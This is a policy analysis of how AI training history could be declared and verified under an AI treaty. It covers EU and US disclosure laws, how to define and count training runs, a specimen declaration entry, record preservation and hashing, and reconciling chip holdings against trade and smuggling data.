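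Baker argues from the nuclear record that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties through hardware would be no worse than those arms control has already managed. He recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it later, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. This approach is sensible for monitoring future activity but riskier for establishing a baseline. North Korea emptied its reactor while the agency was still negotiating over access, and no later agreement could restore the evidence. An AI developer can delete old checkpoints and logs far more quickly, so even a limited first system would need to require developers to preserve them.

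## What developers must already disclose about past training

No law yet requires an AI developer to submit a baseline declaration, but several require developers to disclose some of what one would contain. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to help copyright holders, customers and safety officials, so most of the disclosures concern the training data of models already on the market. A verifier who gathered them all would learn something about those models but very little about any others.

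### Europe's file on each model

The European Union's AI Act requires the most disclosure. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) on the EU market. The European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 1e23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

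Since 2 August 2025 these companies have had to keep technical documentation on each new model. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, it must include the FLOP used in training, the training time, the energy consumption, and how the company obtained and selected its data. *Energy and resource efficiency*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says a company that doesn't know a model's energy use can base the figure on its computing resources. An energy figure calculated from compute can't be used to check the compute figure in the way that electricity records were used to check South Africa's declared output.

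The company gives this file to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, only on request, and does not publish it. A company may therefore have a record of a model's total training compute, which is probably the most useful number in any baseline, that no authority has seen. The main exception is that the company must notify the AI Office of any model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. A model trained with about 4e24 FLOP, like DeepSeek-R1, would normally fall below that threshold.

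Even the FLOP figures may not be comparable. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate them. One uses the chips and how long they ran, and the other uses the size of the model and the amount of data. Two honest companies could use different methods and report different totals for similar runs, so the collection calls for a standard method.

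### What the public summary contains

The Act also requires each company to publish a summary of the content it trained the model on, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage from pre-training to post-training. In it, the company names the large public datasets it used, lists the websites that supplied the most scraped material, and gives the date when it last collected data.

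The summary contains almost nothing about compute. For text, the company ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens (fragments of words), between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box spans a factor of 10,000. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so if training on 10 trillion tokens took 1e24 FLOP, training on 1 billion would take about 1e20.

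Other parts of the form are more useful for tracing where a model came from. A company that modifies an existing model must name the original, but only if the original was already on the EU market. If a developer builds its product on a model it never released, the summary must cover the data from both stages of training, but it doesn't have to name the unreleased model.

The form's section on synthetic data, which is training data generated by another AI model, comes closest to revealing unreleased models. The company must give information about any model that generated the data, including its own unreleased ones. The Commission included this requirement partly to stop companies from avoiding the other questions by passing data through an intermediate model. The company doesn't have to disclose the model's size or training compute, but a verifier would at least learn that the model exists.

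Companies must update the summary every six months if they continue training the model on new data that changes the answers, or sooner if the change is significant. Each version should link to the earlier ones, so a verifier can see what a developer has revised.

### When the old records are gone

Companies that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary of its training data. A developer that released a model in August 2023 therefore has four years to do so. If a company can't find some of the information despite its best efforts, or if finding it would be a disproportionate burden, it must state and justify the gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this rule.

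This concession is sensible, since punishing a company for not producing records it never had to keep would achieve little. But it is easy to abuse, because a company's explanation for a missing dataset list is hard to disprove, and the company has the most reason to lose records that would embarrass it. The notice requires no substitute evidence, such as a supplier's invoice or a statement from the engineers who did the work. A verifier who accepted the same explanation in a baseline declaration would need to know when the records disappeared and who decided to delete them.

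The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, did not change this deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still gives August 2027 as the date by which older general-purpose models must comply. The amendments moved the start dates of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff, to December 2027 and August 2028. They also widened the AI Office's authority over systems built on general-purpose models, but created no duty to report past training.

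### The Commission starts asking

The duty to publish a summary could not be enforced in its first year, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. Large developers made use of the delay. For *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) built a grading scheme for the summaries but found only five to grade. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The summary for Apertus, an open model from the research group Swiss AI, earned top marks throughout, and the one for Hugging Face's SmolLM also passed comfortably.

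As of March 2026 they had found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some developers had published a paragraph or two about training data elsewhere, far less than the form requires. Small research teams had managed the task, which undermines the argument that it is too hard. The four passing summaries may still contain false answers, because the scheme mainly grades how fully and clearly a developer answers the questions.

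In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced the move in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The AI Office sent legally binding requests for information to two groups of developers. One had to explain how they secure, test and monitor their models. The other had to explain how they comply with copyright law and to supply detailed summaries of their training data.

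Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts more than thirty companies in the second group alone and says that none had published a detailed summary or joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives "more than thirty" as the total for both subjects. By either count, missing summaries were common a year after the duty began. Some of these companies may not have been late, since a company that sells only older models has until August 2027.

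As of 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission had not named the companies that received requests, and a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

A company that ignores a request, or answers it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if its summary is missing or defective. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the company's answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can also evaluate the model.

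These are serious powers, and the penalty for incomplete answers is particularly important for a baseline because it covers omissions as well as lies. But each request concerns compliance with duties that attach to particular models. The Commission's notice also rules out checking the summaries work by work or checking whether a company used a specific piece of content. The AI Office can detect a badly completed form much more easily than a well-completed but false one. The Commission has, however, added 38 staff to the office and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

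### California looks back to 2022

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems that developers have made available to the public since January 2022, including versions they have substantially changed through retraining or fine-tuning. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites under twelve headings, as set out by Mondaq. These include the sources of the data, the number of data points, the use of synthetic data, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data.

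One heading would help to date a training run, because the developer must say when it first used each dataset during development, and a model can't have learned from a dataset before that date. But the early disclosures were too general for this. OpenAI and Anthropic both addressed all twelve headings, but they described broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed data and material from users, without identifying any specific dataset.

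The law doesn't require developers to submit anything to a regulator and sets no penalty of its own. In early 2026 it was unclear how the state would enforce it. xAI sued, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that a federal court in California rejected the challenge in March and that xAI is appealing.

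The trade-secret objection has some force against a public summary because competitors can read it, and a developer facing copyright lawsuits has another reason to be vague. The objection is weaker against a confidential declaration to a regulator, which a verifier would usually prefer anyway because the developer could include far more detail. Orr doubts that finer detail about data would be enough even if companies supplied it, since a list of contents doesn't explain why a developer chose them or what it filtered out. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to hold companies responsible for harm, but an accurate list would still be a large improvement for establishing a baseline.

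### What SB 53 counts but doesn't collect

California's other law, SB 53, addresses catastrophic risk from frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must report serious incidents to the state, publish how they manage risks, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries give California some information about models that no customer has seen, but not a list of them.

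The compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that follows. A developer that spends 9e25 FLOP on a model and later adds 2e25 has exceeded the threshold, with a total of 1.1e26. Developers need a running total for each model to know whether SB 53 applies, but the law doesn't require them to send that total to anyone. A developer that stops at 9.9e25 has no frontier model to report, and the state has no figure to confirm that it stayed below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that better methods could also make it possible to build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. From 2027, the state's technology department must report each year on whether to change the threshold.

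Opinions differ on how well the state can check what it receives. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates stronger federal rules, says the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by lead writer Scott Singer and others, is more hopeful. It describes a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. It urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

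The advocacy group's view seems more accurate for a baseline, because the power to question a company's submissions does little to uncover a model the company left out.

SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Legislators reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, and the EU's maximum is 3%.

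### New York, Illinois and an abandoned federal rule

*Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 also relies on companies to disclose how they manage risk. Such laws give a state a better view of a developer's current safety practices, but they don't establish what it trained in the past.

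The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement that was closer to a baseline. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing models with more than 1e26 FLOP of training compute. The reports had to cover the companies' training activities, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 1e23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

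The order required reports on hardware as well as models. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 1e20 FLOP per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and total computing power. The order did not cover smaller clusters or require a history of every run. The department proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024, but had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

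In September 2026 CNA found no federal law that generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior or new capabilities that have not caused concrete harm. The Federal Trade Commission can still pursue a company that misleads people about the safety of its products. Anthropic is circulating a draft bill that would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. If Congress passed such a bill without requiring developers to report past training, they could end up disclosing less about it than they do now.

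### What companies volunteer

Developers also disclose some things voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice, which offers a standard way to meet several of the Act's duties, including technical documentation. Signatories must still publish the data summary, but Blankvoort and colleagues could find none for companies including OpenAI and Google.

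The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. These reviews could give the government useful evidence of what those models could do on a given date. But the agreements create no legal duty to submit a model, so a model could exist without having been reviewed.

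Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* of December 2025 scores how much developers disclose about their main models. It found that companies were among their most secretive about training data and training compute. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to about 40. According to Orr, how companies acquire their data is especially obscure. The index measures only public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still have excellent internal records. But the low scores suggest that a verifier can't expect to fill the gaps from published material.

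In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose to the federal government how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If companies had to name the models they use for this work, the disclosures could reveal internal models that no customer has ever used. They would still omit any model that a developer had trained and then set aside.

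### What is still missing

Under current laws, developers generally have duties for a model once they sell it, release it or judge it risky enough to report. A full baseline would start with the developer's computers and account for everything trained on them. The table shows how far the existing rules fall short of this.

| What no current regime collects | Closest existing disclosure | What remains hidden |
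|---|---|---|
| A list of unreleased models | The EU's question about models that generated training data; California's confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Any unreleased model that made no training data and raised no reportable risk, and the compute behind all of them |
| Abandoned training runs | None | How much compute they took, why they stopped and whether usable checkpoints survive |
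| Experiments and small test runs | None | Their number, purpose and combined compute, which may be large even if each run is small |
| Total computing capacity, owned and rented | Training compute for each model in the EU's technical documentation | How many chips the developer had, and what they did when they were not training a declared model |
| A full list of training runs | The EU's separate files on marketed models, which the AI Office sees on request | Runs that led to no marketed model, and any means of showing that the files add up to everything |

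## Writing the declaration and preserving the records

Existing disclosure laws mostly apply to models that a company sells or releases. A baseline declaration has to cover more than these models, so the drafters must define who files it, how far back it goes, the smallest training run it must include, and what the entries list. A developer can use a gap in any of these definitions to leave out a model without lying.

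### Who should file

The developer is the obvious choice to write the declaration, because only its staff know what they trained, on what data and from which starting model, but it also has the most to hide. A cloud provider's bills can help check how much computing the developer used, though they are weaker evidence when the provider is also a major investor in the developer, as several are.

Baker and colleagues propose that the owners of large clusters report what they own and that the users report what they ran. A list of data centers is the less sensitive declaration, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared comparable information when they gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases. A declaration of use is more sensitive because, in this design, it includes model weights and training code, which a competitor would want to steal.

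The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each state to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s within 120 days, and to update the register at least every 90 days. The register covers the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected, but not what they were used for in the past.

A state might also help one of its companies hide a run. Baker and colleagues propose making providers and host governments responsible for reporting violations. Then, if a government failed to report a large violation on its territory, that would suggest the government was involved.

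The developer and the chip owner should probably file separately, before either has seen the other's declaration, with the state passing on both declarations unedited. The developer should also answer for companies it has bought and for training that contractors did on its behalf. Otherwise a model could be missing from the record because the firm that trained it no longer exists.

### How far back to go

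The shortest option is to have no lookback period. The developer lists the models it holds on the start date and doesn't explain how it made them. This is quick and may be enough for a simple cap on new runs, but it gives no compute totals and omits any model the developer has sold or deleted.

A fixed period, such as the last three years, covers most of a developer's training compute if the developer has been growing quickly. If its yearly training compute has quadrupled every year, the latest year accounts for 75% of all the training compute it has ever used, and the latest three years for 98%. The weakness is that when a verifier finds an undeclared model, the developer can say the model finished training a month before the period began.

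Drafters could instead require the developer to declare the full ancestry of every model it still holds or has passed on, whatever the model's age. This removes the cutoff for the models that matter most, but some of the records will no longer exist, and a developer that started from someone else's model may never have had them.

The declaration should probably cover every run from the last three years and the ancestry of every surviving model, with honest gaps allowed in the older part. The rules should also set a calendar date for the start of the three-year period, as California's training-data law did with January 2022. If the three years are instead counted back from the day a law takes effect, each month of negotiation removes a month of history from the declaration.

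### How small is too small

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats a compute threshold as a first filter that selects models for closer examination and needs regular updating. For a baseline, the threshold also determines the amount of paperwork. An H100 running at half its peak speed takes about 5,600 hours to perform 1e22 FLOP, so a developer with 100,000 of them could complete up to 156,000 such runs in a year, but only 1,560 runs of 1e24 FLOP.

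Checking for smaller runs is also harder. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system in which inspectors sample a developer's chips for traces of forbidden runs. If the developer had 100,000 chips, a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 (about 3e23 FLOP) would take roughly 24,300 chip inspections a year, compared with 771 for a run of about 1e25 FLOP. These figures are for monitoring new runs on specially equipped chips, but a verifier checking old runs would face the same trade-off between catching smaller runs and limiting the number of inspections.

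A high reporting threshold encourages developers to split their runs. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold at half the size that matters. This catches a run split into two equal parts but not one split into twenty.

A safer rule would cover runs of every size. Developers could write a full entry for each run above 1e23 FLOP, a single line for each run between 1e22 and 1e23, and a monthly total of chip-hours for everything smaller. The 1e23 and 1e22 figures match the post-training limit and the reporting threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft. A few small runs would still need full entries, such as those that used data about dangerous pathogens or produced a model that failed the developer's own safety tests.

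### Listing models, runs and chips

A list of models is short, and a verifier can test the models on it, but it omits training that produced no lasting model. A list of runs gives the training history, although what it includes depends on how the rules define a run. Chips are the easiest of the three to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with chips, locating them through self-reports and inspections and then monitoring them.

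The declaration lists models, training runs and chips because each list exposes gaps in the others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a check in which a verifier matches every publicly available model to a verified training run. If they all match, none of the public models came from a hidden run. This check doesn't cover unreleased models, but training those also used chips, and the verifier can ask what the chips on the list were doing. To hide a run, the developer would have to falsify all three lists consistently.

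### What counts as one run

Counting training runs requires rules for where each one begins and ends. Under a workable definition, a run begins when the developer creates a new set of weights or loads an existing model to change it, and ends when the developer stops updating those weights or starts a new stage of training with a different purpose. A run that crashes and resumes from a checkpoint is still one run. Each run gets an identifier that the developer never reuses for another run.

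The total for a model is then the compute of every different run in its ancestry:

C(m) = sum of FLOP(r) over all distinct runs r that led to model m

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 3e24 FLOP, then makes two post-trained versions using 1e23 and 2e23 FLOP. Including pre-training, the versions' totals are 3.1e24 and 3.2e24 FLOP. The developer has used 3.3e24 FLOP altogether, not the 6.3e24 you get by adding those totals, because both versions share the same pre-training.

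Looser definitions omit runs in several ways, one of which is to leave out pre-training that someone else did. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only the modification. If the original model took 3e24 FLOP to train, a company could add 9e23 FLOP without taking on these duties. If it added 1.2e24 FLOP, its documentation would cover that amount but not the original 3e24. This sensibly spares small businesses paperwork, but a baseline has to include all the compute used to train the model.

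The declaration will leave out post-training if the rules cover only how the developer first created each model. This omission mattered less when the EU was drafting its AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on post-training for reasoning and on other methods that rules often don't count.

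One of these methods is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student trained with 5e22 FLOP may owe much of its ability to a 2e25-FLOP teacher. The EU's guidelines count the original model's compute when determining whether a distilled version is covered, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). They also count compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A baseline entry should name the teacher and give the amount of data it produced, but leave the teacher's compute out of C(m), since the student didn't inherit its weights. If the teacher was a competitor's online service, the developer won't know its training compute and can only name the service.

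Merged models are easy to miss. A developer can make one by averaging the weights of two models, but a definition of training based on optimization may not cover averaging, and the compute it takes would fall below any threshold. Whether a model belongs on the list should therefore depend on its total, C(m). Merging the two post-trained versions above gives a model with a total of 3.3e24 FLOP. To keep the list manageable, a developer could group small variations on one model into a single family.

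Computer clusters often log each restart of a training run as a new job, so a 3e24 run that crashes often enough could appear as forty jobs of 7.5e22 each, all below 1e23. Reused names can instead make separate runs look like one. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026), a small study of image classifiers, reports that its run numbers restarted in each phase of data collection, so removing duplicates by number would have merged unrelated runs. Two of its datasets were also 2 and 10 runs short because some jobs had produced no record. The cluster's scheduler may have stopped those jobs before training began. A missing record is therefore not always a sign of cheating, though cheating would leave the same gap.

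A rule that covers only finished models misses abandoned runs. A developer may stop a 2e24 run because the results are disappointing or because it has a better idea, and still have a checkpoint stronger than anything the new rules would let a competitor train.

### DeepSeek's true but partial figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of training the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 model. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which are H100s with slower connections between chips. Preparing the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

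DeepSeek's reported number of chip-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data that the training took 2.9e24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported.

The $5.576 million in DeepSeek's report covers only the official training of V3. It excludes earlier research and test runs, so it isn't the cost of developing the model, though many people quoted it that way. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, which could supply 17.9 million chip-hours in a year. The declared training would take less than a sixth of that. The published figure doesn't show what DeepSeek used the cluster for during the rest of the year, or whether it had other clusters.

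Before a final run, a company usually runs experiments at various sizes, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases, according to Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute*. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes such work in unusual detail. For one stage of post-training, the institute tried four values of the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four took 36,864 chip-hours, about seven times DeepSeek's figure for all of V3's post-training. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their top speed, each trial used about 1.3e22 FLOP, enough to need its own line in the declaration.

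DeepSeek did nothing wrong by publishing a narrower figure and explaining what it left out. But if a company put the same kind of figure in a baseline declaration, the declaration would omit most of the company's training history even though every number in it was correct.

### A specimen entry

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that companies keep an "AI bill of materials" for each model they use that records its architecture, data sources, fine-tuning history and later modifications. A baseline entry needs similar information, plus the hardware and compute used. This example entry is for an invented run.

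| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | K-2025-014 |
| Purpose and outcome | Pre-training of a 70-billion-weight model; completed |
| Dates | 3 March to 21 April 2025, with four restarts and three days offline |
| Site | Data center address and hall; name of the cloud provider, which files its own declaration |
| Chips | 4,096 H100s; serial numbers in the chip register |
| Chip-hours | 4.52 million |
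| FLOP | 6.3e24 from model size and data; 6.4e24 from chip-hours |
| Parent model | None; the weights started from random values |
| Data sources | 15 trillion tokens of web pages, licensed books and code, including 0.8 trillion generated by the model from run K-2024-031 |
| Stored checkpoints | 60 saved and 12 kept, including the final one; the developer deleted 48 in June 2025 under its usual storage policy |
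| Evaluations | Names and dates of tests, the checkpoints tested, and the full results |
| Later runs from this model | K-2025-019 and K-2025-022 |
| Uncertainty | 6.0e24 to 6.7e24 FLOP; chip-speed logs are missing for nine days |
| Hashes | One for each kept checkpoint, the code, the data list and the logs |
| Responsible people | The engineer who led the run and the executive who signed the entry |

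The entry gives a FLOP figure from each of the two usual methods. The first counts operations. Training a model that uses all its weights on every token takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total is 6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3e24 FLOP. The second multiplies chip-hours by 3,600 seconds, by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed the developer achieved, here 40%. In *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers counting operations when enough information is available, because the hardware method usually involves guessing how efficiently the chips ran. A verifier should ask for both figures, since a large difference between them would need explaining.

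The rules also have to define how to count operations at different precisions, because chips can do low-precision operations faster. Scher and colleagues would use the higher of the raw number of operations and the equivalent number at 16-bit precision.

The uncertainty field lets a developer admit that its records are imperfect without inventing an exact number. But a developer could also use it to hide a training run. An error of 5% in this entry is about 3e23 FLOP, three times the level at which a separate run would need a full entry. The developer should therefore explain the width of its range, and the verifier should be suspicious if every range is wide in the same direction.

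### Keeping the evidence before the rules exist

Developers routinely lose many records as old logs expire and staff delete files they no longer need. Once developers know that a verifier is coming, some will also delete records deliberately to keep the verifier from seeing them.

The duty to preserve records should therefore come first, and take effect on the day a government announces it. American courts similarly require companies that reasonably expect a lawsuit to stop deleting relevant documents. AI developers should have to keep checkpoints, training code, lists of data, job logs, test results and computing bills. They should also record what they have already deleted, and when. Cloud providers should have the same duty, since their bills and usage logs may outlast the developers'.

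A government has few ways to compel AI companies to preserve records before it has passed a law. It could make preservation a condition of its contracts with them, or pass a short preservation law while it debates the rest. Two states beginning negotiations could both promise to stop deletions immediately. Neither could check that the other had kept its promise, but a log that later went missing would count as a breach rather than routine deletion.

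Storage is cheap compared with training. For the specimen run, twelve checkpoints with everything needed to resume training would take up about 12 terabytes, and the training data about 60. Baker and colleagues use a storage price of $90 for 2 terabytes. At that price, one copy of the checkpoints and data would cost a little over $3,000. The run itself would cost about $9 million at $2 per chip-hour.

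Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Training data can contain medical records or private messages, which privacy law may require a company to delete. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the risk, including encrypted storage in the data owner's country, letting owners keep their own data, storing only a small random sample, and deleting data after a few days if nothing looks wrong. The last two could work for monitoring new activity, but they are poor choices for a baseline because the verifier may not arrive until years after the run. When a developer has to delete personal data, it should record what it removed and why.

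Someone also has to store the files. A verifier that kept the weights of every leading model would be a prime target for thieves and foreign intelligence services, while a developer that kept them could alter or delete them. Shavit would have the developer keep its training transcripts (the code, settings, data order and checkpoints that would let someone repeat a run) and give the verifier only their hashes. That is a reasonable compromise for weights and data, but the verifier can keep its own copies of smaller and less dangerous files, such as bills and job logs.

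### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. *Who Governs the Machine?* recommends SHA-3, a standard family of hash functions, for checking that nobody has altered a model's weights.

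In a baseline, the developer calculates a hash of each file and submits it to the verifier, who records the date. Instead of submitting thousands of hashes, the developer can list them all and submit a hash of the list. If the verifier later asks for a checkpoint, the verifier calculates its hash again and compares it with the original. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the developer submitted the hash.

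The verifier can't reconstruct a checkpoint from its hash, so sharing the hash reveals almost nothing. Very short files are an exception. If a file contains only a FLOP total, anyone with the hash could hash likely totals until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

A hash doesn't show that a file is true or that no other files exist. A developer could falsify a job log before lodging its hash, and the false log would match that hash from then on. It could also hide a model by not lodging a hash for it.

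Shavit's system reduces both problems for new training by having the chips save and hash parts of the model at random moments, so the developer can't choose what to record. But this requires special software built into the chips, and hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features had already been sold by 2023. For past runs, the verifier has only the hashes the developer decides to provide.

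Those hashes are most useful if the developer has to submit them early, before it knows which files the verifier will ask for or what its cloud provider will declare. A developer that wants to lie must then commit to one version of events without knowing what evidence it will have to match. If the developer later claims to have lost a file, the verifier at least knows that the developer declared it and when it submitted the hash.

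## Checking that every chip and data center is declared

The verifier has to check that all hardware is declared before it checks the declared training runs, because a run on undeclared chips appears in no declared log. Suppose a developer declares 20,000 chips and accounts for every hour of their use, but keeps another 5,000 in a building it never mentioned. The log for the 20,000 chips is accurate, and the declared training still matches the declared capacity because the hidden chips are left out of both totals.

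Chips are the easiest part of the declaration to check, and training a frontier model requires a great many of them, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Few companies make AI chips, whereas a data center can be built almost anywhere, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites.

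### Adding up the chips

A verifier can estimate how many chips a country should have from records that its AI developers don't control:

expected holdings = chips made there + chips imported − chips exported − chips destroyed

The verifier compares the result with the total that owners have declared. For a single company, purchases replace manufacture and imports, and resales replace exports.

Suppose sales and customs records show that 500,000 H100s entered a country that makes none. Traders exported 60,000 of them and owners destroyed 10,000 in front of witnesses, so 430,000 should remain. Owners declare 418,000, which leaves 12,000 missing. They say 9,000 of these broke and were scrapped, but nobody kept a record, and they can't explain the other 3,000. The gap is less than 3% of the expected total, but 12,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could finish a 1e24-FLOP training run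 in under two days, and 3,000 could finish it in about eight.

Broken chips are a problem because the accounts alone don't show whether a missing chip failed or was hidden. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. This can't help with chips that owners threw away earlier. For those, the verifier would have to look for warranty claims, returns to the manufacturer or the discarded chips themselves. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give owners a reason to hand them over.

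Timing also creates gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies mostly on the revenue that chip vendors record when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can then pass before the chips are running in a data center. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. At that rate, a one-month delay would leave the equivalent of about 670,000 H100s in transit. The rules should therefore set a single counting date and make manufacturers, server assemblers, warehouses and data centers declare the chips they held on it.

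As the TPU figures show, the number of chips and their computing power in H100-equivalents can differ by more than a factor of two. Researchers usually convert chips to this unit, so a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5. This helps judge what a cluster could train, but the verifier should match individual serial numbers first, because an extra chip in one place can cancel out a missing chip elsewhere in a total.

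### Chips sold, traced and smuggled

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By July the figure was 20.2 million, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which calls the units chips, although Epoch AI normally counts in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. A mix of smaller companies and unknown owners held 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

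Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a verifier could cover most of it by examining five companies' books.

But these estimates come from outside the companies and aren't accurate enough to show whether someone is hiding a cluster. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by type of chip, so researchers estimate the number of each type from revenue and prices. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction of about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, because an earlier version hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. That error was about as large as the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for. A verifier with access to the manufacturers' ledgers should get much more accurate counts.

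Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of US export controls. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000. For 2024 alone, the think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Both ranges are wide because researchers have to extrapolate from known cases.

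Comparing two countries' customs records can also reveal missing shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100s at the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 each. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, since not every server contains AI chips and customs offices can classify the same shipment differently.

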